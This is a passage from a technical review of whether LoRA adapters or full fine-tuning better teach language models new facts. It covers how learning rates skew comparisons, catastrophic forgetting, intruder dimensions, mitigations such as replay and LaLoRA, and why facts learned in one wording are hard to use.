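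The same problem affects comparisons between versions of LoRA. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary LoRA with nine variants, many introduced with claims of large improvements. Once every method had a suitable learning rate, their best scores were within 1 to 2% of one another.

A poor setting can also make full fine-tuning look worse than it is. Rathore, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *How Much is Too Much?*, trained two models on general knowledge questions (MMLU), grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and medical exam questions (MedMCQA). They tried LoRA at five ranks from 8 to 128.

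| Model and test | Before training | LoRA, lowest to highest score | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 37.0% | 57.2–57.4% | 53.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 81.7% | 65.4–71.1% | 56.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MedMCQA | 45.5% | 50.8–51.9% | 49.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 31.2% | 65.5–66.2% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 58.3% | 66.9–75.0% | 71.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MedMCQA | 11.3% | 21.2–32.1% | 27.7% |

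LoRA's best rank beat full fine-tuning in all six rows, even though the adapters covered only the attention layers. But Rathore and colleagues used the same learning rate for both methods, which is unlikely to suit both. Full fine-tuning lowered Llama's GSM8K score from 81.7% to 56.3%, which looks more like damage from training than a limit on what the method can learn.

The medical scores don't reliably measure new knowledge either. The test questions differ from the training questions, so a model could remember every fact from training and still lack the facts the test requires. Qwen also started at 11.3%, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Since an answer counted only if it matched the correct one exactly, much of Qwen's improvement probably came from learning the answer format. Its scores didn't rise or fall steadily with rank; the highest was at rank 16 and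 the lowest at rank 128.

*Intrinsic Sequence-Likelihood Confidence in Retrieval-Dominated Extractive QA* (2026) also reports no advantage for full fine-tuning, this time on questions that models had to answer from memory. The researchers trained with both methods for 1,000 steps but tried only one learning rate for full fine-tuning. Mistral, one of the models, scored about 0.03 after full fine-tuning and 0.084 after LoRA. Both scores are so low that the comparison is weak evidence of how well either method could do with better settings.

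*Industrial-Instruction* (2026) reports the opposite result on industrial technical documents. LoRA barely changed the model, while full fine-tuning raised accuracy from 28.5% to 42%. The paper concludes that LoRA can align a model's behaviour but cannot affect its knowledge. That is too strong, because small adapters have memorized random identifiers that no model could have known beforehand. If an adapter learns almost nothing from a set of documents, bad training is a more likely cause than a limit of LoRA.

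### New facts in small collections

In *Learning New Facts with QLoRA*, Zheng, Warichet and colleagues (2026) report the clearest recent case of LoRA learning new facts. They took map data for 14 small cities and replaced every name with an invented code. The facts included which road is nearest to a certain restaurant and which city contains a certain school. Qwen3-4B trained on 1,938 questions and answers 100 times, then answered 900 questions about the same facts in different wording. Before training, it got 9.9% of these right, about what guessing would give.

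The adapters used QLoRA, a form of LoRA that saves memory by storing the frozen weights at lower precision. These are the scores from the checkpoints closest to 95% on the reworded questions, averaged over five runs:

| Method | Reworded questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 76.1% |
| QLoRA, rank 8 | 79.4% |
| QLoRA, rank 16 | 93.3% |
| QLoRA, rank 32 | 94.6% |
| QLoRA, rank 64 | 90.4% |

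An adapter can learn facts that are entirely new to the model and recall them when the wording changes. It is less clear that LoRA does this better than full fine-tuning, because Zheng and colleagues tried only two learning rates for full fine-tuning, one ten times the other, and chose between them by the loss on the training questions. A rate in between might have done better on reworded questions. The higher LoRA ranks also damaged the model's other abilities more.

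Rank 8 did worse than rank 16 even though it had more than enough capacity for the training set. The rank-8 adapter has around 16 million weights, and the whole training set would hold fewer than 40,000 bits even if every answer were a random six-digit code. Zheng and colleagues set α to twice the rank and used one learning rate for all ranks, so the larger adapters changed the model faster, which may partly explain why they did better.

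When the same team trained Qwen3-4B on 94,000 worked mathematics problems, LoRA and full fine-tuning performed about equally well. Full fine-tuning averaged 42.5% on six mathematics tests, while LoRA averaged 42.6% at rank 16 and 42.0% at rank 32. The model already had much of this skill, so it had less to learn from either method.

Other small studies show no consistent winner. *IKnow* (Zhang, Mai and Flek, 2025) trained two small models on each of two document sets, 3,000 news articles and 50 scientific papers, and then tested them with questions about the documents. With ordinary next-token training, LoRA scored higher in all four comparisons, three of them by less than one point. In the fourth, full fine-tuning on the news articles cut Llama-3.2-3B's score from 34.7 to 0.2, while LoRA raised it to 37.2.

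Rewriting the documents as instructions and responses prevented the collapse. With the best of these formats, full fine-tuning scored 36.8 on the news questions and LoRA scored 38.6. But LoRA wasn't reliably safer. With one format, its score fell to 28.1, well below the model's score before training. Each figure comes from a single run. The scores measure word overlap with a reference answer, which can be fairly high even when the key fact is wrong, so small differences are weak evidence of how many facts the model learned with either method.

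*MiCA Learns More Knowledge Than LoRA and Full Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested the methods on a 300-page German history book, tuning each one separately. Full fine-tuning got 30.4% of 102 multiple-choice questions right, and LoRA averaged 29.4%. The two tied to within one question, but both scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing, so neither method seems to have taught the model much of the book.

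### Web pages from after the cutoff

Öncel and colleagues came closest to a large-scale test of learning new facts by training on recent web pages. On Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA at rank 256 scored 0.534 on questions about news from after the cutoff, just below full fine-tuning's 0.540.

Even that order is uncertain. The paper's main results list separate scores for true-or-false and multiple-choice questions. Their average is about 0.525 for the best full fine-tuning run and 0.495 for the base model. By that measure, LoRA at rank 256 would be slightly ahead.

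The Gemma-3-1B results show how much such a comparison depends on the learning rate. The table gives the same kind of average for questions about events after the cutoff, with α equal to the rank. The base model scored 0.460, and the best single-pass full fine-tuning run scored 0.525.

| LoRA rank | Learning rate 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.0006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.510 | 0.520 | not tested |
| 128 | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.485 |
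| 256 | 0.515 | 0.535 | 0.530 |

At rank 128, LoRA scores 0.020 higher than full fine-tuning with the middle learning rate and 0.040 lower with the highest. A team that tried only one of these rates could have concluded that either method was better, depending on the rate it chose. The best scores are also slightly inflated for both methods, because they are the highest of several runs on the same questions.

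Much of the text in the corpus was not new. In the web crawls that supplied it, only 30 to 40% of the addresses had never appeared in an earlier crawl. The other pages had been crawled before and may or may not have changed, so the corpus could include the same page several times. Its token count therefore overstates how much new text the adapters had to learn. By that count, the corpus should have exceeded the capacity of even a rank-256 adapter on Llama-3.2-3B, which can store only about 780 million bits.

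Even with that overlap, if 30 to 40% of the tokens were new, they would hold 1.8 to 2.4 billion bits, two to three times what the adapter can store. The share of addresses is also only a rough guide to the share of text.

A more likely explanation is that the questions were a weak test of stored facts, as the gains on news from after the training text already suggested. Only about 1% of the questions came from articles in the training text. When the team wrote extra questions from those articles, the models improved by about the same amount, although remembering the articles should have helped. Training Gemma for seven passes instead of one also made almost no difference, even though repetition is normally how a model stores a fact. LoRA may therefore have kept up with full fine-tuning without storing many individual facts.

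The team also compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on only two of its six main models. It didn't try LoRA on OLMo2-7B, which gained the most from full fine-tuning (0.09), so LoRA would have had a larger gain to match.

### Why the 2024 comparison came out differently

In Biderman and colleagues' study, rank-256 LoRA achieved less than two-fifths of full fine-tuning's gain on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark. In Öncel and colleagues' study, LoRA at the same rank achieved about nine-tenths of full fine-tuning's gain on Llama-3.2-3B. If it had achieved only two-fifths, it would have scored about 0.506 instead of 0.534. That difference is nearly twice the 0.015 by which the model's score changed when the team repeated full fine-tuning, so noise is unlikely to explain all of the disagreement between the studies.

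Tuning explains part of the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Changing α and the choice of layers removed more than half of the 2024 gap on code, and later studies show that the learning rate alone can create or reverse a gap. A better learning rate might have closed the rest of the gap on code, but this is only a conjecture, and it is weaker for mathematics.

The evidence that batch size is a cause is less direct. The 2024 batches were six times the size at which Thinking Machines saw the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning shrink, but Thinking Machines tested this only on a small reasoning dataset.

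The studies also measured different things. Thinking Machines compared losses, but *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* shows that a lower loss doesn't always mean better behaviour. On conversations about booking travel, rank-32 LoRA reached a loss of 0.81 on text held back from training, compared with 0.89 for full fine-tuning. Yet when another model judged how correctly each followed the booking procedure, LoRA scored 2.54 out of 5 and full fine-tuning scored 4.11. A model can predict most of the tokens in a conversation well and still take the wrong branch of a procedure, because the choice of branch may depend on only a few of them.

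Some of that difference may come from how the models were trained. The paper describes choosing the best checkpoint for full fine-tuning, but for LoRA it mentions only 20 passes through the data, and LoRA's loss on the held-back text began to rise after three. The difference was also smaller with a second judge, which scored LoRA 3.64 and full fine-tuning 4.32. The choice of measure can't fully explain the 2024 gap, because high-rank LoRA matched full fine-tuning on the same programming test after instruction tuning.

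How far the new text is from what the model already knows probably matters too, but the evidence is indirect. Educational web pages resemble the general text that language models train on, while a large body of code or mathematics requires a bigger change in a model that is weak at both. The base models also differed. Among Öncel and colleagues' six models, those with more pretraining per weight tended to gain less from full fine-tuning, so LoRA would have less to match. With so few models, this trend could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.16). A proper test would run both methods on the same corpus with an older and a newer base model.

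Of these explanations, limited capacity has the best experimental support on instruction data, where lower ranks fell behind earlier. The order of the ranks in the 2024 results also fits this explanation, but it is still an inference for large collections of new facts. Öncel and colleagues' corpus was large enough to exceed the adapters' capacity, but their questions may not have required the information that didn't fit. A decisive test would train on several billion tokens of unfamiliar text, tune each method separately, and test the models on facts that appear only in that text.

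## Which method forgets more?

When each method uses the settings that best teach the new task, models trained with LoRA usually forget less than fully fine-tuned ones. This is partly because the LoRA models often learn less. When the two kinds of model have learned the new task equally well, results are mixed, and the LoRA models sometimes forget more.

### Why new training disturbs old knowledge

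Further training lowers the loss on the new text, and nothing in that loss protects what the model could do before. In plain gradient descent, one new example changes a weight matrix by

$$\Delta W = -\eta\, g\, x_{\text{new}}^{\top}$$

Here x_new is the list of numbers entering the matrix, g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output, and η is the learning rate. The same change alters the output for an old input by

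$$\Delta W\, x_{\text{old}} = -\eta\,(x_{\text{new}}\cdot x_{\text{old}})\, g$$

The old output stays the same if the two inputs are at right angles, and changes more the more they overlap. If a hospital trains a model on its own treatment for pneumonia, the model's answers to general questions about pneumonia can change too, because those questions produce similar inputs. Öncel and colleagues give a similar explanation of forgetting, which is that models store facts in overlapping directions, so writing one association disturbs others.

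The damage also depends on the size and direction of the whole change. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, approximate the loss on the old data after fine-tuning as

$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta_0+\Delta\theta) \approx L_{\text{old}}(\theta_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} H\,\Delta\theta$$

θ₀ is the base model's weights, Δθ is the change, and H is the curvature, which describes how sharply the old loss rises in each direction. The approximation assumes a small change and a base model near a minimum of the old loss. Doubling a change then quadruples the damage, while an equally large change in a flat direction costs almost nothing.

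LoRA freezes the original weights, but a model trained with it can still forget. The forgetting is reversible, though. A user who keeps the adapter separate can unload it and get the base model back exactly.

### Forgetting on code and mathematics

Biderman and colleagues measured forgetting by average accuracy on three multiple-choice tests. HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, WinoGrande asks which noun a pronoun refers to, and ARC-Challenge has school science questions. Guessing would score about 33%. These are the averages for Llama-2-7B at the end of the longest runs:

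| Training | LoRA, rank 16 | LoRA, rank 64 | LoRA, rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, 20 billion tokens | 63.5% | 62.6% | 61.7% | 54.5% |
| Mathematics, 20 billion tokens | 63.7% | 62.7% | 61.6% | 61.8% |
| Code instructions, 16 passes | 60.9% | 51.0% | 51.7% | 41.4% |
| Mathematics instructions, 16 passes | 59.6% | 56.8% | 56.7% | 55.9% |

Full fine-tuning caused much more forgetting than LoRA in training on code, but in training on mathematics it caused almost the same amount as LoRA at rank 256. Lower LoRA ranks generally led to less forgetting, but also to less learning.

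The mathematical web pages are almost entirely in English, which may explain why training on them did little harm. The learning rates may matter too. LoRA's rate was probably too low on code, and on mathematics, where it was higher, LoRA no longer forgot less than full fine-tuning. The three tests measure common sense and basic science, so they could miss the loss of more obscure facts.

### Forgetting at equal learning

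A model that learns little also tends to forget little, so a fairer comparison uses checkpoints that have learned about the same amount. Biderman and colleagues' results include some closely matched pairs. In each cell, the first figure is the score on the new task (HumanEval for code, GSM8K for mathematics) and the second is the general average.

| Training data | LoRA, rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
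|---|---|---|
| Code | 22.4%, 61.7% (20 billion tokens) | 21.8%, 59.9% (4 billion tokens) |
| Code instructions | 49.8%, 63.1% (4 passes) | 49.7%, 44.6% (8 passes) |
| Mathematics | 20.3%, 62.0% (16 billion tokens) | 22.4%, 62.9% (4 billion tokens) |
| Mathematics instructions | 62.5%, 59.9% (4 passes) | 64.1%, 59.9% (2 passes) |

On raw code, most of LoRA's seven-point advantage in the final scores disappears, but on code instructions its advantage is very large. On mathematics, full fine-tuning learned slightly more than LoRA with no extra forgetting. Biderman and colleagues conclude that LoRA can offer the better trade-off for code and full fine-tuning for mathematics, though they doubt the methods differ fundamentally.

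Liu and colleagues argue that this comparison is still unfair to full fine-tuning because it tests each method only at the learning rate where it learns the most. Lowering the rate makes full fine-tuning learn less and forget less. They tried a range of rates on GPT-2 small and Llama-2-7B, saving checkpoints during training. For every GPT-2 checkpoint trained with LoRA, they found a fully fine-tuned one that had forgotten less and learned at least as much. Higher LoRA ranks generally gave a better trade-off than lower ones. Full fine-tuning had the same advantage on Llama-2-7B after one pass through the mathematics instructions. When they compared the methods only at the rates that produced the most learning, they reproduced Biderman and colleagues' result.

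The full fine-tuning had to use the same optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) that had trained the base model, or a closely related one, because switching to a different kind increased forgetting. The Llama test also covered only mathematics, where the earlier results already favoured full fine-tuning, so it can't account for the large gap on code instructions.

The learning rate seems to have contributed to that gap. In Biderman and colleagues' experiments, the best rate for full fine-tuning was 0.00005 on code instructions, 0.00001 on mathematics instructions and 0.000005 on the broad Tülu mixture. After four passes, the general averages were 51.2%, 59.0% and 65.2% respectively. Forgetting rose with the rate, but the datasets also differed.

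Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found a case that favours LoRA. They trained the small model RoBERTa-base on six classification tasks until both methods reached about the same accuracy. On all six, LoRA did less damage to the model's ability to predict its original training text. But they used only one learning rate for full fine-tuning, so Liu and colleagues' objection also applies here. When Shuttleworth and colleagues raised LoRA's learning rate on one task, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning at similar accuracy.

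### Teaching a stream of facts

Forgetting can be much worse when a model learns isolated facts one after another. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) taught 1,000 trivia facts in sequence to a model with 1.3 billion weights. Each batch contained 64 paraphrases of a single fact. The model's score on NaturalQuestions, a set of general questions, fell by 89% after full fine-tuning and by 71% after LoRA.

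A third method trained only selected slots in a memory table built into a modified model, choosing slots that the model used heavily for the new fact and rarely for general text. The score fell by only 11%, and the model learned the new facts at least as well. Restricting which weights can change therefore greatly reduces forgetting if the weights that other knowledge depends on stay fixed. LoRA limits the number of trainable weights but doesn't select them on this basis.

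The percentages make the difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning look larger than it is, because the model was poor at NaturalQuestions to begin with. It scored about 0.14 on F1, which here measures word overlap. The headline results also come from an optimizer called AdamW. When the team used plain gradient descent instead, the runs included two pairs with nearly equal learning:

| Training | Learning rate | New facts (F1) | NaturalQuestions (F1) | Loss on GSM8K |
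|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest rates, almost no change | – | 0.36 | 0.14 | 1.5 |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 1.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.002 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 1.7 |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 2.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 2.0 |

In the pair that learned less, the two methods forgot the same amount. In the other pair, LoRA kept more general knowledge, but full fine-tuning reduced mathematics performance less. In both pairs, LoRA's learning rate was ten times that of full fine-tuning, the ratio Thinking Machines recommends.

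Even a tiny adapter can make a model much worse at things it could already do. Pletenev and colleagues used a rank-1 adapter on the MLP layers to teach Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct between 1 and 3,000 facts it did not know. The adapter has fewer than 2 million weights, about 0.02% of the model's total. After ten passes over the data, they tested the model on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

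| New facts taught | New facts recalled | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.7% | 38.2% |
| 1 | 100% | 68.2% | 35.9% |
| 10 | 100% | 61.5% | 30.5% |
| 100 | 98% | 66.3% | 30.4% |
| 500 | 100% | 64.9% | 29.0% |
| 3,000 | 98% | 57.9% | 29.4% |

The adapter had enough capacity for the facts, but storing them lowered the model's MMLU score by almost ten points. Training on ten facts lowered the score more than training on 500 did, apparently because the model began repeating a few answers. It answered "Alençon", a French town, 9,393 times across the test prompts, while the most common answer before training appeared 661 times.

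Training also made the model less likely to decline to answer. It declined 3,189 times before training, 758 times after learning one fact, and never after learning ten. Some of the lower scores may therefore reflect this change rather than lost facts.

Pletenev and colleagues also retested the model on all 21,036 of their questions. After it learned 500 facts, it answered 9.6% of the questions more reliably than before and 19.5% less reliably. After 3,000 facts, the figures were 22.2% and 23.5%, but the taught facts account for about 14 points of the 22.2%. The study shows that LoRA can cause serious forgetting, but not whether it causes more than full fine-tuning, which the study didn't test.

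### Why web text did less harm

Öncel and colleagues trained six models on 6 billion tokens of web text, and the models lost very little overall. Each model's average across 13 general tests stayed within one point of its original score. Five of the six also improved on questions about news from before their knowledge cutoff. For the base model Llama-3.2-3B, full fine-tuning and LoRA at ranks 128 and 256 all scored between 0.530 and 0.537 on those older questions, so neither method had an advantage.

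The stable averages hide many changes to individual answers. On true-or-false questions about older news, OLMo2-7B corrected 26.0% of its answers and spoiled 9.3%. Llama-3.2-1B corrected 7.7% and spoiled 10.2%. The team pooled 191 pairs of such rates from different models, learning rates, datasets and LoRA ranks, and fitted a line:

$$\text{forgetting} = 0.60 \times \text{acquisition} + 0.025$$

Acquisition is the share of questions that changed from wrong to right, and forgetting is the share that changed from right to wrong. For a run with 20% acquisition, the expected forgetting is about 14.5%. For each additional answer gained, runs lost about 0.6 previously correct answers, and no run gained many answers without losing some.

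Some of those losses are probably not forgotten facts. A model that is guessing on a true-or-false question may switch from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, after almost any training. For events after the cutoff, a correct answer before training can't have come from memory of the event. On the multiple-choice questions about recent events, which are harder to guess, Gemma-3-1B lost only 1.5% of its answers and gained 6.2%. The value of 0.6 is therefore better read as a measure of how far answers move together than as a measure of facts lost.

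Differences between the web text and Lin and colleagues' stream of facts could explain the smaller net loss. Most of the web pages came from addresses that had been crawled before, so training repeated some of what the models had already learned. Öncel and colleagues regard this as accidental replay (replay means mixing old data into new training data). Web batches also cover many subjects, so an update that helps with one page but harms general English will raise the loss on other pages, and later updates will counteract the harm. A batch that only restates one fact about a swimmer's drug ban contains no other text to provide that correction.

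Lin and colleagues also tested a case between these extremes. They trained on 1,824 short Wikipedia passages, with a batch of varied rewrites for each one. Full fine-tuning and LoRA learned much better from this material than from single facts. Both matched the performance of the memory method but still forgot more. Variety within a batch thus helps with learning, but it doesn't prevent forgetting when every example comes from one passage.

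These studies used different models, tests and learning rates, so they can't show how much each cause contributes. A more direct test would scatter Lin and colleagues' 1,000 facts through general web text and keep the learning rate the same. The forgetting seen with the stream of facts is probably more relevant to a company with a narrow set of manuals, unless the company mixes in other text.

### Intruder dimensions

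Shuttleworth and colleagues found a pattern in the weights that accounts for some of LoRA's forgetting. They applied singular value decomposition to each weight matrix before and after training, and compared the strongest singular directions. Full fine-tuning mostly made small adjustments to directions that were already there. LoRA often added strong new ones, which the researchers call intruder dimensions. A direction y in the trained matrix is an intruder if

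$$\max_i \cos(y, x_i) < \varepsilon$$

where the x's are the singular directions of the original matrix and ε is a chosen threshold. The cosine is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a direction can have a cosine as low as 0.016 with every one of the original directions, so a new direction can be unlike all of them at once.

In Llama-2-7B, the team found intruders in adapters of ranks up to 256, but not in a rank-2,048 adapter trained on mathematics. Fully fine-tuned models almost never had any among their ten strongest directions. Across LoRA runs on RoBERTa with different learning rates, the number of intruders had a rank correlation of 0.97 with forgetting and no significant correlation with accuracy on the new task. For Llama-2-7B, the correlation with forgetting was weaker, at 0.59.

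To test whether intruders cause forgetting, the researchers weakened the strongest one in each matrix after training:

$$W = W_0 + \Delta W + (\lambda - 1)\,\sigma\, u v^{\top}$$

W₀ is the original matrix, ΔW is LoRA's change, and σuvᵀ is the intruder's part of the trained matrix. Setting λ to 1 leaves the trained matrix unchanged, and setting it to 0 removes the intruder. The table shows the relative change in accuracy on the new task, then the relative change in forgetting, measured by loss on text like Llama's pretraining data.

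| Llama-2-7B adapter | λ = 0.7 | λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, rank 16 | −2.7%, −28.2% | −15.0%, −46.5% |
| Mathematics, rank 256 | +0.5%, −15.5% | −0.1%, −33.3% |
| Code, rank 16 | −0.1%, −13.2% | −1.6%, −37.5% |
| Code, rank 256 | −0.9%, −7.0% | −4.3%, −12.8% |

Weakening intruders usually reversed much of the forgetting with little loss of the new skill. When the researchers weakened original directions of similar strength, forgetting increased. This is good evidence that intruders contribute to forgetting, though weakening one also shrinks LoRA's overall change to the weights, which should reduce forgetting anyway. Shrinking the whole adapter by the same amount would be a closer control. Intruders can't be the general cause of forgetting, since fully fine-tuned models forget without them.

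Intruder dimensions may explain why LoRA did badly when researchers trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging the adapter into the model after each task and starting a new one. The intruder dimensions accumulated, and LoRA models lost their earlier abilities faster than fully fine-tuned ones, especially at low ranks. Someone who updates a model every month would do better to keep the adapters separate than to merge each one into the model.

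*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the opposite for BERT, a similar small model. Average forgetting on earlier tasks was 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA. But LoRA had less to forget because it had learned less, and the fully fine-tuned models still had higher average accuracy at the end, 64.5% compared with 59.5%.

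### Reducing the damage

Replay addresses the cause most directly, since with old examples in the training data, the loss rises whenever an update makes the model worse at them. The Hitachi team used it by mixing general Japanese text into their software manuals. Most models' original training data is not public, so users have to substitute a similar dataset, which can be small and partly synthetic. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, a 2026 paper on keeping safety training intact, the researchers took 5% of the safety prompts, had the trained models write new responses to them, and added these to a set of mathematics problems. This helped the models keep their safe behaviour. Lin and colleagues object that replay takes more resources as a model accumulates more training to rehearse.

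Pletenev and colleagues' results show that the mixture must be chosen carefully. Adding one known fact for each of the 3,000 new ones raised the MMLU score from 57.9% to 62.3% but lowered recall of the new facts from 98% to 92%. With ten known facts for each new one, recall fell to 48% and MMLU to 55.4%. The extra examples were short questions and answers like the new ones, so they added many more updates without much variety. General text might have preserved the MMLU score better.

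A lower learning rate is the simplest remedy for either method. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) finds that low rates tend to preserve the base model's features and abilities. Öncel and colleagues saw both gains and losses rise with the rate, and the difference between them was largest at intermediate rates, around 0.00001 to 0.00005. At the highest rates, two of their models lost more answers than they gained. Stopping early also helps. On the Tülu mixture, Biderman and colleagues' fully fine-tuned model had a general average of 66.0% after two passes, slightly above every LoRA model, and 62.1% after six. It gained almost nothing in conversation from the extra passes.

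Other common adjustments reduce forgetting less. Biderman and colleagues tried weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, and attention dropout, which randomly disables attention links during training. Neither reduced forgetting much compared with ordinary full fine-tuning. Switching to a different kind of small adapter doesn't reliably help either. In *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026), ordinary LoRA had the lowest average forgetting in 9 of 12 settings. Sawada and Goyal's penalty, which spreads LoRA's change over more directions, worked better. It reduced forgetting at every rank of 16 or above, on average, in three models trained on mixed data.

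A curvature penalty discourages changes in the directions where they would do the most harm. Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, call their version LaLoRA. Before training, they run a little general data through the model and use the squared gradient of each adapter weight to estimate its curvature. They then add a penalty to the training loss:

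$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i h_i\,(w_i - w_{i,0})^2$$

Each h is the estimated curvature for one adapter weight, w₀ is the weight's starting value, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Weights that matter little to the old data can move freely. The team trained Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K with rank-16 adapters and measured forgetting on the same three tests as Biderman and colleagues. One comparison used a plain penalty that treats all adapter weights alike.

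| Method | GSM8K | General average |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 24.8% | 60.9% |
| Plain penalty, set to favour learning | 24.8% | 63.3% |
| Plain penalty, set to favour retention | 18.4% | 65.7% |
| LaLoRA, set to favour learning | 25.3% | 63.5% |
| LaLoRA, set to favour retention | 24.0% | 64.9% |

LaLoRA recovered four points of general accuracy while losing less than one point on GSM8K. With settings that favour learning, it did hardly better than the plain penalty. Its curvature estimates became useful with settings meant to keep as much old knowledge as possible, where the plain penalty blocked much of the learning. The general data for these estimates came from the same three benchmarks that measured forgetting, which may have helped, but estimates from WinoGrande or ARC-Challenge alone also reduced forgetting on all three. Mathematics problems draw largely on skills the model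 already has. Teaching it thousands of arbitrary facts may require larger changes to the adapter, in which case the same penalty could block more of the learning.

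## Do the facts learned become usable, whichever weights are trained?

A model can predict a document almost perfectly and still fail to answer questions about it. When this happens after LoRA training, the cause is often the training text rather than LoRA, so switching to full fine-tuning may not help. With either method, a model that has seen a fact in only one wording tends to recall it only when prompted with similar wording.

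### Facts tied to one wording

Allen-Zhu and Li demonstrated the problem in 2023, the year before they measured capacity, using the same kind of invented biographies for 100,000 people. Each biography gave six facts in six sentences. The researchers trained all the weights of small models from scratch on all the biographies. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people and tested them on questions about the other half.

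With one biography per person, the models predicted the first token of each fact in the biographies with more than 99% accuracy, but answered under 10% of the test questions correctly. They answered many more correctly when the biographies were varied.

| Biographies of each person | Test questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five, in different words but the same order | 41% |
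| Five, in the same words but different orders | 70% |
| Five, in different words and different orders | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read each fact from the model's internal numbers at different points in a biography. With one biography per person, a classifier could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until the text reached the point just before the employer's name. The model had learned to predict the employer from all the preceding text, including the birth date and the university. A question gives only the person's name, so those other cues are missing. With five varied biographies per person, the classifiers could read nearly every fact as soon as the person's name appeared.

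Neither LoRA nor full fine-tuning on the questions fixed this. With full fine-tuning, the model learned the answers for the first half of the people almost perfectly but still failed on the second half. A model with 682 million weights, trained on each biography 1,350 times, also failed. Mixing the questions into the original training raised accuracy on the second half to 86.6%, even with one biography per person.

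These models had trained only on biographies, so the problem is probably milder in a model pretrained on the web. In the same study, varied biographies of some people also improved answers about people who had only one. A pretrained model has already seen plenty of varied text about other people and products, which may help it in the same way. But a more recent experiment found that variation still matters in pretrained models.

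### Stating a fact and using it

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) compared how usable facts become after LoRA and after full fine-tuning. They taught Qwen3 models invented facts such as "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C." They trained either on the fact repeated in two fixed formats or on 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact.

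The researchers then asked new questions, such as whether a Zorvathine container would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. They graded each answer in two ways. Strict grading required the right conclusion, while lenient grading also accepted an answer that stated the fact without answering the question. The gap between the two scores shows how often a model could state a fact but not use it.

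The gap was 26 to 28 points after training on repeated statements and 3 to 4 points after training on varied examples. These ranges cover rank-16 LoRA and full fine-tuning on the four-billion-weight model, and LoRA on the eight-billion-weight one. The team chose the learning rate for full fine-tuning to give about the same lenient accuracy as LoRA, so the experiment can't show which method learns more facts, but it does show that training all the weights doesn't by itself make a fact usable.

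Continuing to repeat the statements for 192 steps didn't help either. The model still recalled the facts well but got no better at applying them. Training on 24 varied prompts that only asked the model to recall or reword the fact cut the gap from 27.4 points to 5.4. The model therefore didn't need worked examples of every use.

Varied data also reduced forgetting. The researchers taught a model 20 facts in sequence with LoRA, merging each adapter into the model before starting the next. At the end, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts if it had trained on repeated statements, and 46% if it had trained on varied examples. In a further experiment, forgetting depended on the data used for the later facts. Accuracy on an earlier fact was 44 to 48% after the model learned the next ten from varied examples, and 8 to 9% after it learned them from repeated statements,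 regardless of how it had learned the earlier fact.

This distinction can help find the cause when a model fails to learn a set of documents. If the model can complete sentences from the documents but can't answer questions about them, the training text probably needs more variety. If it can't complete the sentences either, the cause is more likely to be the learning rate, the length of training or the adapter's size.

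### New facts and hallucinations

Teaching a model new facts by fine-tuning may also make it hallucinate more. Gekhman and colleagues trained PaLM 2-S on question-and-answer sets with different shares of facts unknown to the model. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it learned them, it began giving more wrong answers to other questions, which the researchers treat as a measure of hallucination. They varied only the data, so the experiment doesn't compare LoRA with full fine-tuning.

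A simple formula fitted the results well:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

N is the number of training examples, and the other two terms count the known and unknown examples the model has learned so far. If half the examples are known and the model has learned only those, the predicted accuracy is about 40.6%. Once it has learned the unknown half too, the predicted accuracy falls to about 36.4%.

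Stopping early, after 5 to 10 passes, avoided most of the harm because the model had learned few of the unknown facts by then. Early stopping therefore doesn't help someone who wants the model to learn those facts. When the training set contained only unknown facts, accuracy on questions the base model had always answered correctly was 95.6% at the early stopping point and 55.8% after 50 passes. When the training set contained only well-known facts, accuracy stayed above 98%, which means long training alone did not cause the drop.

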